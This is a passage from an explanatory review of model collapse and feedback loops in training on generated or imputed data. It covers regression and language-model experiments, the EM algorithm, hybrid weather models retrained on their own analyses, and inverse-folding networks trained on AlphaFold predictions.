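More of the later models' text consisted of passages to which the first model assigned high probability, which indicates a loss of variety. But these models also wrote passages that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the ninth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse, doubling the perplexity, so repetition was not the only cause of the decline.

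Unlike the bell-curve loop, this design used real text as prompts in every round, which kept the models closer to the original data than a fully closed loop would. It also differed in using beam search, a method that compares several continuations and keeps the most probable one. Beam search removes unusual wording from even a perfect model's output, so some of the lost variety probably came from beam search and not from repeated training.

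Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). According to Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the 2023 study compared three ways of using the data: replacing the real images with generated ones, adding generated images to a fixed real set, and mixing in new real images each round. In one experiment, StyleGAN2, a face generator, was trained on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures. The distance between the statistics of its images and those of real photographs doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Researchers later disputed whether this counts as collapse.

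### Replacing or accumulating the data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression. In each round, a fitted model produces new labels for the same inputs, with random noise added, and the next model learns from the labels. If E is the error of the first model, which learned from real labels, replacing all labels each round gives an error of t·E after t rounds, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown. If each round instead adds its labels to all earlier ones, the error is

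E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The batch from round t makes up only 1/t of the accumulated data. Its noise therefore enters the fit with a weight of 1/t, and the squared error with a weight of 1/t².

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which they discarded the real data but made each new generated set as large as the accumulated set would have been.

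| Models trained | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 E | 1.0 E | 1.0 E |
| 2 | 2.0 E | 1.5 E | 1.25 E |
| 10 | 10 E | 2.9 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100 E | 5.2 E | 1.63 E |

More data slows the growth of the error, but the growth stops only if the old data is kept. In that case, the original labels make up 1% of the accumulated set after 100 rounds, yet the error is only 63% higher than at the start.

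The neural network experiments mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When generated data replaced the earlier data, the loss rose in every configuration, and it rose faster at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose probable words more often. When generated data was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules behaved similarly over eight rounds, except that most of the damage from replacement came in the first round on generated data.

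Accumulation worked less well with faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. With replacement, the networks ended up generating a single face. The error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly, and the generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

The regression result doesn't predict this continuing rise, because it assumes that each fit is right on average. Suppose instead that every fit adds the same systematic error c, for instance by blurring an image slightly. After t rounds, the bias is t·c with replacement and c·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) with accumulation. The bias with accumulation is 2.9c after ten rounds and 5.2c after 100, so it grows more slowly, but it has no upper limit. This may explain the result for faces, since variational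 autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, repeated the comparison on three tasks: fitting bell curves in several dimensions, fine-tuning language models, and making kernel density estimates, which approximate a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point. Replacement led to collapse on all three. With accumulation, the test loss did not diverge, even though the share of real data approached zero.

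They also tested a compromise in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose computing budget grows more slowly than the web. The loss worsened slowly, but it is less clear whether it keeps worsening. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the loss in this regime as apparently stabilising, but say that no theory covers it. In a rough calculation for estimating an average, the error levels off at about three times that of the first model, which supports their description. As with full accumulation, a systematic error would keep growing.

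### How much fresh real data is enough?

Fresh real data can do what accumulation alone cannot, which is to make later models better than the first. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove this for a very simple language model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting. In every round, the latest model generates a share f of the data and the rest is new human text. If all data sets have the same large size, the errors of successive models follow

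new error = E + f² · previous error,

and settle at E / (1 − f²). With half of the data generated, the final error is 1.33 E. With 90% generated, it is about 5.3 E, so a small fixed share of fresh data protects less well than keeping all the old data.

If the data sets stay the same size, the error never falls below E, because each model is trained without the real data from earlier rounds. If the data sets grow without limit, any constant share of fresh text brings the error down to zero. The fresh share can even shrink in proportion to 1/t, as long as the total grows in proportion to t². In that case, the amount of new human text per round still increases.

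Bakshi and Chakraborty find that without any fresh data, accumulation keeps the error bounded but brings no lasting improvement. More generally, they prove that if a second data set contains no information about the world beyond what was in the first, then for every way of learning from the second, some way of learning from the first does at least as well. The theorem concerns what is possible in principle. An actual training method may not extract everything from the original data, so it could still benefit from generated examples. The theorem also doesn't apply to web text that a larger model has rephrased, because that model has learned from other data.

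Their experiment with a GPT-2-style model on film plots from Wikipedia broadly matches the theory. It started from 1,000 real plots. Perplexity rose sharply with training only on generated plots, while with accumulation it didn't improve or get much worse. Perplexity fell only in a run with fresh plots, apparently the one with a constant fresh share. The paper gives that share as a quarter in one place and three quarters in another, so the experiment can't show how much fresh text is needed.

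Fresh data also do not remove every error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators that receive a fixed share of new real samples each round, and finds that truncation error, which arises because the generating process has to stop at some point, is enough to make the models drift from the real distribution. In the simple calculation with a systematic error c in each round, a constant generated share f limits the bias to c/(1 − f), which is 2c for f = 0.5 and 10c for f = 0.9.

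#### The golden ratio

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, calculate the best balance for linear regression with more parameters than examples. In each round, every input receives both a new real label and a label from the previous model. The next model learns from a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the real label. Each round then adds noise in proportion to w² + (1 − w)² and carries over a share (1 − w)² of the old random error. In the long run, the random error is

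(w² + (1 − w)²) / (w(2 − w))

times the error from real labels alone.

| Weight on real labels | Long-run random error relative to real labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

The lowest value is at w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Generated labels help here because the previous model retains information from earlier real labels that the procedure has discarded. A developer who kept and averaged all the real labels could do much better, because the random error would keep falling towards zero. Garg and colleagues note that storage limits, privacy rules or changes in the data can prevent this.

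The figure of 0.62 is a weight on paired labels for models that fit their training labels exactly, not a general recommendation for how much of a training set should be real. For ridge regression, which deliberately keeps the parameters small, Garg and colleagues find that the best weight lies between 0.5 and 1 in the cases they could solve, and that it rises as the data become less noisy. If no new real labels arrive after the first round, the best weight on the original ones is 1, so generated labels only do harm. When new inputs arrive each round and only some of them have real labels, collapse is unavoidable at some ratios of parameters to examples.

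#### A guarantee for many possible outcomes

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, look for a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability when both accumulate. Their model chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, and they assume that humans produce every outcome at least occasionally and that training errors are limited. Earlier work had measured error by the straight-line distance between two probability distributions, which becomes small when there are many outcomes, even if the distributions share none. With a measure that doesn't have this flaw, the guarantee requires much more human data.

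The required ratio of human to generated examples depends mainly on the probability of the rarest outcome. With perfect training and a temperature of 1, at which the model samples exactly according to its learned probabilities, the formula gives a ratio of slightly more than 8 to 1 for a fair coin and about 20,000 to 1 if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%.

This rate is sufficient but can be far higher than necessary, though Marchi and colleagues present it as a minimum. In the same case of perfect training at temperature 1, their own equation shows the model moving towards the human distribution at any ratio above zero. Low temperatures do require more human data because they suppress rare outcomes in every round, but the result doesn't show how much more.

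### Filtering the generated samples

Developers can also remove generated samples before training. Bakshi and Chakraborty analyse a detector meant to distinguish human from generated text. If 20% of the collected text is human, and the detector discards 10% of the human text and keeps 30% of the generated text, the filtered set is 43% human but contains only 42% as much text as before.

Detection becomes harder as the generator improves. If the probabilities that the human and generated distributions give to any set of texts differ by at most 10 percentage points (a total variation distance of 10%), then even the best possible test that discards 10% of the human text must keep at least 80% of the generated text. If 20% of the dataset is human text, this filtering raises that share to only 22%. Detectors are therefore most useful when the generated text is poor, but the small differences they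 miss can build up over many rounds.

A verifier checks whether a sample is correct, regardless of where it came from. For example, a program can run generated code against tests, and a proof checker can check a generated proof. This adds outside information to the loop, so the limit that Bakshi and Chakraborty prove for closed loops doesn't apply. Suppose a model solves 24% of mathematics problems, about the same as the Pythia model that Du and colleagues trained on its own unchecked answers. If a verifier accepts 90% of the model's correct solutions and 5% of its wrong ones, 85% of the accepted solutions are correct.

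The verifier's errors can compound over many rounds. Suppose it always accepts one wrong answer but only 90% of correct ones, and each new model reproduces the accepted mix. The ratio of that wrong answer to correct ones then rises by about 11% per round, reaching about eight times its starting value after 20 rounds. A verifier also can't restore valid solutions that the model has stopped producing. Marchi and colleagues warn that filtering depends heavily on the verifier's quality and takes considerable computing power.

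### Several models learning from each other

Text on the web comes from many models, and each may later train on the others' output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network of arrows from each source to the models that learn from it. They treat real data and models that no longer change as stable sources. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

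For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, Wu and colleagues prove that a model collapses if and only if it receives data from a learner that gets no data from a stable source, either directly or through other models. In one of their examples, a model learns only from itself and collapses. A second model learns from both the first model and a stable source, but it also collapses because the data it keeps receiving from the first model contain that model's growing error. A model trained entirely on generated data can remain accurate if those data trace back to a stable source.

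An anchored model can still be wrong, because a frozen model counts as a stable source even though it learned from a limited sample, and its errors stay in the network. The theorem rules out only errors that keep growing from round to round. It also assumes that all models are meant to learn the same distribution, which is doubtful when companies train their models to write in different styles.

### What counts as collapse

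Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers define it as any increase in error, while others require a catastrophic or unlimited increase. Other definitions involve vanishing variety, the loss of rare cases, categories that disappear or blur together, invented examples, or a change in how much additional data helps. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

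Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite conclusions from the same result. When StyleGAN2's error doubled and then levelled off, Alemohammad and colleagues saw collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the language models of Shumailov and colleagues. In an earlier version of that experiment, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

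When a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to its own samples, Schaeffer and colleagues point out, its error grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because rare values disappear. This happens only if the variance estimate divides by n − 1. With maximum likelihood, which divides by n, the expected squared distance from the original curve never exceeds 2σ². If collapse is defined as unlimited error, only the first version collapses, although both end up producing a single value.

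Their main objection is that the most alarming results come from an unrealistic setup in which all data is replaced after each round. In practice, real and generated text accumulate together, training sets grow, and developers filter them. Some proposed remedies also rest on unrealistic assumptions. For instance, Zhu and colleagues' proof for token-level editing requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion every round, but in their own experiment it declined only slightly.

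Schaeffer and colleagues add that collapse can take a very long time. In the counting model, the number of rounds until only one item is left grows with the size of the data set. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Rare items can still disappear much sooner. An item with ten expected copies has an 82% chance of disappearing within 100 rounds of replacement, however large the data set is.

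Even if the error is bounded, as the objection holds, later models can still be worse than the first. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper by Alemohammad's group, distinguishes mitigating the damage, where the error levels off above that of the first model, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. According to the paper, no known method achieved full prevention in a closed loop without outside knowledge. The theorem by Bakshi and Chakraborty helps explain why. Accumulation without fresh data only mitigates the damage, and a 64% larger error could matter in practice.

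Models can recover from collapse if real data are still available. In the equation from Bakshi and Chakraborty, when half the training data are fresh, each round removes three quarters of the model's excess error, however bad its predecessor was. Some warnings still go further than the evidence, such as the claim in Xie and Hu's *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that recovery is nearly impossible, which is true only if the real data are gone.

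Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose some rare cases, and call for more research on how many and how quickly. The studies of accumulation don't answer these questions, because they mostly measure average error, which hardly changes when a rare item disappears. Accumulation keeps every original item in the data, but a network can still stop producing an item that remains in its training set, as happened with the glasses in the generated faces.

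## When a model fills the gaps in its own training data

When each model learns only from samples that an earlier model generated, nothing corrects the errors that build up. If the data set instead keeps its observations and the model refills only the gaps, the observations pull each new version back towards the real values. This loop can reach the best estimate that the observations allow, but it can also turn a small systematic error in the filling model into a large one.

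### The EM algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) gave a general theory of loops of this kind, which statisticians had long used for particular problems. EM stands for expectation-maximisation. In each round, the expectation step uses the current model and the observed data to estimate what the missing data would contribute. The maximisation step refits the model as if this estimate were real data, and the next round starts from the refitted model.

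Their first example has 197 animals in four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model with one unknown number π gives these categories the probabilities 1/2 + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4. The calculation would be easy if the first category came in two parts, one with probability 1/2 and one with probability π/4, but the record contains only the total of 125. Starting from a guess of π = 0.5, the expectation step assigns 25 of the 125 animals to the second part. The maximisation step then gives

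π = (25 + 34) / (25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 0.608.

The next round gives 0.624, and the estimates settle at 0.627. Towards the end, each round leaves 13.3% of the previous error.

That 13.3% is the fraction of missing information, the share of the complete data's information about π that the unrecorded split would have supplied. Dempster and colleagues show that this fraction generally sets the rate at which the error shrinks near the solution. If there are several unknowns, those that the data constrain least converge most slowly. Dempster and colleagues also prove that no round makes the observed data less probable under the model, but the loop can still stop at a local optimum instead of the best possible answer. If several answers fit the observed data equally well, the starting guess can determine which one the loop reaches.

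Estimating an average shows the same behaviour with less algebra. Suppose that a share f of the temperatures in a record is missing at random, and that the model fills every gap with its current estimate of the average. Then

new estimate = (1 − f) · observed average + f · old estimate,

so the distance from the observed average shrinks by the factor f in every round. If the observed average is 15 °C, the first guess is 11 °C and half of the values are missing, the next estimates are 13, 14 and 14.5 °C. With 90% missing, the estimate is still 1.4 degrees too low after ten rounds. Both loops end at 15 °C, which anyone could have calculated at the start by ignoring the gaps. The infill makes some calculations easier, as with the animals, but it adds no information.

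The fraction of missing information can be much smaller than the share of missing values. Suppose that temperatures come in pairs from neighbouring sites with the same average, the same scatter and a correlation of 0.9, and that one value in each pair is missing. The best fill is the current estimate of the average plus 90% of the neighbour's departure from it, so the current estimate has a weight of only 10% in each filled value. Filled values make up half of the record, so each round of filling and re-estimating the average leaves only 5% of the previous error.

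### How a loop amplifies a fixed error

EM assumes that the model has the right form, so that the filled values are right on average once the loop has converged. Real filling models may have a systematic error that retraining doesn't remove. Suppose that every filled value is too high by c compared with the current estimate of the average. If the estimate starts at the correct value, one pass makes it too high by f·c. The next pass starts from this biased estimate and adds c to the filled values again. The bias stops growing when

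bias = f · (bias + c), and therefore bias = f·c / (1 − f).

The loop thus multiplies the bias of a single pass by 1/(1 − f). With c = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Filled fraction f | Bias after one pass | Final bias of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 9.9 |

Repeating the procedure hardly changes the bias when few values are missing, but when 90% are missing, it makes the bias ten times larger, bringing it to nine times the error the model adds each round.

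Setting K = 1 − f and m = c turns this into (1 − K)m/K, the steady bias of a reanalysis. A reanalysis already carries its infill from one cycle to the next, but its forecast model stays fixed. Retraining that model on the analyses adds a second loop, in which c can also change.

Nearby observations limit the amplification as well as speeding up convergence. In the example with paired sites, half of the values are infill, and c = 0.1 gives a bias of 0.05 after one pass. Further passes raise it to only 0.053, because the observed neighbour largely determines each filled value. The risk of amplification is therefore greatest where a model fills large regions without nearby measurements.

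### Lost variance and multiple imputation

Filling gaps with the average makes a record too uniform. If the observed values have variance σ² and a fraction f of the record is missing, filling the gaps with the observed average reduces the variance to (1 − f)σ². When half the values are missing, the standard deviation is 29% too small. Estimating those values from a neighbouring site with a correlation of 0.9 still removes almost a tenth of the variance, because the best estimates of missing values vary less than the values themselves.

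Dempster and colleagues therefore distinguish problems where single filled values are enough, such as estimating an average with a known variance, from problems where they are not. Variances and correlations belong to the second group because they depend on squares and products, and the expected square of an uncertain value is larger than the square of its expected value. EM adds this difference in the expectation step. In the temperature example, the estimated variance then approaches σ² instead of (1 − f)σ².

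Someone who needs a complete data set can draw each missing value at random from the distribution that the model predicts. This restores the variance, but the filled record still appears to contain more measurements than it does. For example, suppose a record has 100 values with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 of them are infill. A user who treats all 100 as observations will calculate a standard error of 0.10 for the average, while the standard error based on the 50 real observations is 0.14.

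Donald Rubin, who co-wrote the EM paper, developed multiple imputation to solve this problem. The method produces several completed data sets, each with different random draws and with slightly different model parameters that are also consistent with the observations. The user runs the same analysis on every set and averages the results. With M sets, the variance of the final estimate is

W + (1 + 1/M) · B,

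where W is the average variance calculated within a set and B is the variance of the estimates between sets. In the example, W and B are both about 0.01. With many sets the total is 0.02, which gives the correct standard error of 0.14. B makes up half of that total, the same as the fraction of missing information, so disagreement between the sets shows how much the result depends on infill. ERA5's ten parallel versions serve a similar purpose, although their spread is too small to give reliable uncertainties.

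Multiple imputation doesn't remove a systematic error. If the model makes every filled value too high by c, all the completed datasets share the error, so the between-imputation variance B doesn't show it.

### Values that are missing for a reason

These results also assume that the missing values do not differ systematically from what the observed data would predict. Dempster and colleagues assume, roughly, that no value is missing because of what it would have been. Sensors that fail in extreme weather violate this assumption.

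Suppose wind speeds follow a bell curve and a gauge fails whenever the wind is more than one standard deviation above average, which happens 16% of the time. The average of the recorded winds is then 0.29 standard deviations too low, and their standard deviation is 21% too small. A loop that fills the gaps from the recorded winds settles on these wrong values no matter how many rounds it runs. Filling the gaps with random draws reproduces the same narrow distribution. The model fits the recorded winds well, so nothing inside the loop reveals the error. The filled values are on average 1.8 standard deviations too low (c), and multiplying this by the fraction of values that are missing (f = 0.16) gives the error of 0.29 in the overall average.

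The loop can work if the model includes the reason for the gaps. Dempster and colleagues describe a version of EM for values known only to lie above or below some limit. If the record shows that the gauge failed because the wind exceeded a known speed, the expectation step considers only speeds above that limit. This removes the bias if strong winds follow the assumed curve. If a barometer keeps working through the storms and its readings fully account for the gauge's failures, a model that uses pressure can also fill the gaps without bias.

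### Alternating assimilation and training

Forecasters can build a similar loop by alternating data assimilation and neural network training. In each round, the assimilation uses the current network as its forecast model, and the network then trains on the resulting analyses.

Brajard, Carrassi and colleagues (2020), in *Combining data assimilation and machine learning to emulate a dynamical model*, tried this on Lorenz 96, a chaotic system of 40 variables arranged in a circle, often used as a toy atmosphere. At each of 40,000 time steps, they observed a new random selection of 20 variables and added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first network took values interpolated between the observations as input, but its loss counted only observed positions, so it was never trained to reproduce interpolated values. In later rounds, the loss gave less weight to values with higher estimated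 uncertainty from the assimilation.

After up to 50 rounds, the analyses had a typical error of 0.80, less than the noise in the observations. Interpolation alone had an error of 2.32, and assimilation with the true equations had an error of 0.34. The network had therefore learned much of the system's behaviour without access to a complete observation of its state. Its forecasts became clearly worse when fewer than half of the variables were observed, although Brajard and colleagues think this threshold is specific to Lorenz 96.

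The network also produced too few extreme values, and noisier observations made its forecasts less variable. This may be partly because it trained on one best estimate of each state instead of the full range of states consistent with the observations. Brajard and colleagues measured forecast error against the true system and kept the network from the round with the lowest error. In practice, a weather service would have to use real observations to choose a stopping point.

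Wikner, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Using Data Assimilation to Train a Hybrid Forecast System*, trained a network to correct a flawed physical model. In their main test of retraining, the true system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves along a line, and one coefficient in the physical model was 20% too large. They observed 16 of 64 evenly spaced points. The first two rounds of retraining clearly reduced the analysis error at both observed and unobserved points, and later rounds helped less. Forecasts stayed useful for about 10% longer after one round, and later rounds did not extend this further.

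The loop worked in this experiment even though the gaps were always in the same places, so fixed observing locations don't by themselves prevent it from working. But the task was easier than correcting a weather model, because the physical model had the same simple error everywhere. In separate tests where the physical model had no error to correct, adding the neural network didn't help, and it made the forecasts somewhat worse in the simpler of the two test systems.

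### A weather model retrained on its own analyses

*Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, by Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues, reports the first test with a realistic model of the atmosphere, which had mixed results. This is the small loop mentioned in the first section. The physics-based part of the hybrid, SPEEDY, has a grid spacing of about 300 km and only eight vertical levels. The machine-learning part learns to combine SPEEDY's six-hour forecast with its own description of the recent weather.

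They treated ERA5 as the true atmosphere, which let them measure errors everywhere. Every six hours, they took values from ERA5 at 500 fixed points on each level, about 11% of the grid, and added random noise of 1 K to temperature and 1 metre per second to each wind component. Training covered 1981 to 2009, and the test year was 2011.

Elliott and colleagues compared SPEEDY alone with three versions of the hybrid. The first learned from ERA5, which served as the truth in this experiment. The second learned from analyses that used SPEEDY as the forecast model. The third learned from analyses that used the second hybrid as the forecast model instead. The table gives the change in analysis error for 2011 compared with SPEEDY alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

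| Quantity | Trained on the truth | Trained on SPEEDY's analyses | Retrained on the hybrid's analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, upper level (about 12 km) | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| East–west wind, upper level | −22.5% | −10.8% | −11.9% |
| Temperature, middle level | −22.7% | −2.8% | −1.5% |
| Temperature, near the surface | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Humidity, near the surface | −48.5% | −0.1% | +8.3% |
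| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

At the upper level, the loop worked much as intended. Training on imperfect analyses improved temperature half as much as training on the truth did, and retraining added a little more. Near the surface, the first hybrid in the loop was slightly worse than SPEEDY, and retraining made it clearly worse. The version trained on the truth did best at this level, so the hybrid could learn the correction, and the problem was mainly in the analyses it learned from.

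Much of the difference probably comes from how well the observations could correct SPEEDY's errors. At the upper level, the observations seem to have corrected enough of its bias for the analyses to contain useful information about those errors. Near the surface, large biases remained. SPEEDY's coarse grid smooths out mountains, which puts the ground at the wrong height and so makes the surface pressure wrong. The error in surface pressure was near 17.5 hPa with SPEEDY alone and in both rounds of the loop, compared with 1.3 hPa after training on the truth.

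The assimilation scheme assumed that the background had no bias, so it could not identify this error as systematic. Retraining couldn't remove it either, because the analyses used for training included the error as part of the real atmosphere. Temperature error increased most near the poles and over ice, where the hybrid performed poorly even when it was trained on the truth. Retraining amplified these errors, especially their systematic part. Over most southern continents it reduced the random errors, so the global figure of +13.5% combines large local increases and decreases in error.

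These results are consistent with a loop amplifying a systematic error that its observations don't correct, but they don't confirm the formula f·c/(1 − f). Each observation corrects values up to 1,000 km away, so the share of information missing was far below 89%. Elliott and colleagues also retrained the model only once. The near-surface error might have levelled off after a few more rounds, as the formula predicts for a fixed c, or the growing error in the training data might have increased c each time.

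In forecasts, all three hybrids soon beat SPEEDY, even for quantities whose analyses had become worse. After one to three days, both hybrids in the loop also had smaller errors for most variables than the one trained on the truth. Part of this advantage came from smoother forecasts, which would be a disadvantage in an ensemble that should show the full range of possible weather. Elliott and colleagues suspect that retraining did poorly because of their assimilation scheme, not because of a basic limit of the method. They suggest estimating the surface pressure bias during assimilation, or giving the hybrid the real terrain heights as input.

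### Estimating the state and the model together

Another approach is to adjust the network during assimilation, so that it learns from the differences between forecasts and observations without treating a finished analysis as the truth. *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) describes a simplified form of this method. In its tests, estimating the network's parameters and the system's state together gave lower analysis and forecast errors than using a network trained beforehand.

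Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues (2024), in *Online model error correction with neural networks*, applied the method to ECMWF's physics-based forecasting system in research experiments. Their version of 4D-Var estimates the network's parameters p along with the starting state x. In simplified form, it minimises

J(x, p) = (x − background)²/σb² + (p − previous p)²/σp² + Σ (observation − H(x, p))²/σo²,

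where H now runs the physical model together with the network's correction. The middle term limits how far the parameters can move in one 12-hour window. When Farchi and colleagues allowed larger changes, the network showed signs of fitting noise, and when they allowed only very small ones, it learned little. The network has about 1.2 million parameters, less than 2% of all the quantities that 4D-Var estimates, and including them added almost nothing to the computing cost.

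They first trained the network on operational analyses from 2017 to 2020, then let it continue learning during the summer of 2022. The continued learning reduced temperature errors above 100 hPa (about 16 km) by up to 30% compared with leaving the pretrained network unchanged. A network without pretraining also learned to correct much of the error in the stratosphere within three months, because model errors there are large and change slowly, which makes them easy to learn. Measured against independent observations, the full system also gave better forecasts than ECMWF's standard method in much of the lower atmosphere, although short-range temperature forecasts at 850 hPa were slightly worse.

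Joint estimation, like variational bias correction, needs anchor observations. Without them, the network could learn an instrument's error as if it were an error in the model's physics.

*Building a performant hybrid model framework for the IFS* (Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later tests, a correction learned from successive windows in 2024 did not carry over to forecasts for 2025. A network that learns in date order may retain only the errors of recent weeks, while many model errors change with the seasons. The newer method processes eight windows from different parts of the training year in parallel, and *Building a robust hybrid model framework for the IFS* (Chrust, Farchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improves results on new data.

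This method apparently starts each window from an existing analysis and adjusts only the network, so it no longer refills the gaps during training. That avoids some of the feedback, but it also means that a better network doesn't immediately produce better analyses. The loop would resume if ECMWF used the corrected model to produce new analyses and then trained on those.

### Learning to generate images from incomplete ones

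Researchers have also used EM to train diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training one normally requires many complete, clean images. Rozet, Lanusse and colleagues developed a method that needs only incomplete and noisy ones (*Learning Diffusion Priors from Observations by Expectation Maximization*, 2024). In each round, the current diffusion model generates possible complete versions of every damaged image, and the next model trains on them. The damaged images stay the same throughout, so every completion has to agree with real data.

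The method draws completions at random, so it can keep the variety that filling with averages removes. But drawing them correctly is difficult, because a standard diffusion model learns to generate images freely, and forcing its output to match a damaged image requires approximations. If the approximations make the completions wrong in the same way each time, the next model learns the error, just as it learns c in the simple loop. Rozet and colleagues propose a better approximation. *DiffEM* (2025) instead trains the model to complete damaged images directly, and reports consistently better results than earlier EM methods that adapt a freely generating model.

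No such method can recover what the data never show. If the damage hides different random pixels in each photograph, the collection can reveal what belongs in every part of the picture. But if the same corner is always missing, many models fit the data equally well, and what the final model puts there depends on its design and starting point. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Training Clean Diffusion Models from Corrupted Observations* (2024) explicitly assumes that the measurements contain enough information to determine the distribution of clean images. It also finds that a few clean images help training, probably because they rule out some wrong solutions.

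### Has any weather service closed the loop?

No weather service is known to operationally use a learned model that produces analyses and then trains on them. ECMWF has run a machine-learning forecast model operationally since February 2025, according to *Integrated Forecasting System*, alongside the physics-based system, whose assimilation supplies the analyses. The hybrid version of the physics-based system was still in testing in April 2026. In the United States, the NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Transforming NOAA Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (2026) sets out options for bringing machine learning into assimilation.

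Learned models do not always remain stable when they provide the background for one analysis after another. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty, particularly with real observations. Its system, ClimaX-LETKF, produces analyses from real observations without a physics-based model. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) calls the results of such experiments mixed. It cites a system that used only surface pressure observations. That system produced accurate global analyses with a physics-based model but diverged from the real weather when learned models made the forecasts.

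The same paper tests a more limited role for the learned model. An ensemble of its forecasts estimates how background errors are correlated, while a different model can supply the background. This worked at least as well as using a physics-based ensemble. The learned model affects how far each observation corrects the analysis, but its forecasts do not have to fill the gaps directly.

Forecasting networks that train on ERA6 will learn from its neural-network corrections in the stratosphere. This would become a feedback loop only if one of these networks helped produce a later reanalysis.

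## Infill in protein structures, carbon-flux records and web text

Weather networks learn artifacts from values that a physical model filled in. Networks trained on predicted protein structures have a similar problem, and global maps of carbon uptake probably do too. Generated web text is harder to treat as infill, because most of it doesn't replace a missing original.

### Predicted protein structures

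A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories have determined some of these shapes by experiment, and the Protein Data Bank collects them. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind network, predicts shapes from amino-acid sequences, and the AlphaFold database contains its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Each prediction is conditional infill because it starts from the protein's real sequence.

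Inverse-folding networks take the shape of a protein's backbone and predict which amino acid belongs at each position, which helps researchers design new proteins. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, tested whether predicted shapes can replace experimental ones in training. They collected 19,392 proteins that had both, keeping only predictions with an AlphaFold confidence score above 70 out of 100. The predicted and experimental shapes differed by about 0.2 ångström on average, compared with a distance of about 1.5 ångström between neighbouring carbon atoms in the backbone.

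They then trained five networks on each version and tested them on 1,575 other experimental structures. The table gives the percentage of amino acids that each network predicted correctly. The last column shows the results after a repair step, described below.

| Network | Trained on experimental structures | Trained on predicted structures | Trained on repaired predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
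| GraphTrans | 32.8 | 27.1 | 30.6 |
| GVP | 34.8 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3 | 26.5 | 35.2 |
| PiFold | 43.7 | 17.7 | 35.4 |

All five networks did worse after training on predictions, and the two most accurate ones lost the most. The predicted shapes are too regular. For one type of backbone bond, the variance in length is almost four times larger in the experimental structures, and the angles between atoms also vary more. Some of that extra spread may be experimental error rather than real variation, but a network has to handle both when given an experimental structure.

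A second test used predicted structures as input. PiFold got 62.9% of the amino acids right when trained on predictions, compared with 44.3% when trained on experimental structures. The predictions must contain clues to the sequence that experimental structures lack. This is plausible because AlphaFold computed each shape from the sequence, so small details of the geometry may reveal the amino acid at each position. Tan and colleagues say that training on predictions consistently gave the best results in this test, but ProteinMPNN is an exception. It got 30.5% right when trained on predictions and 41.9% when trained on experimental structures.

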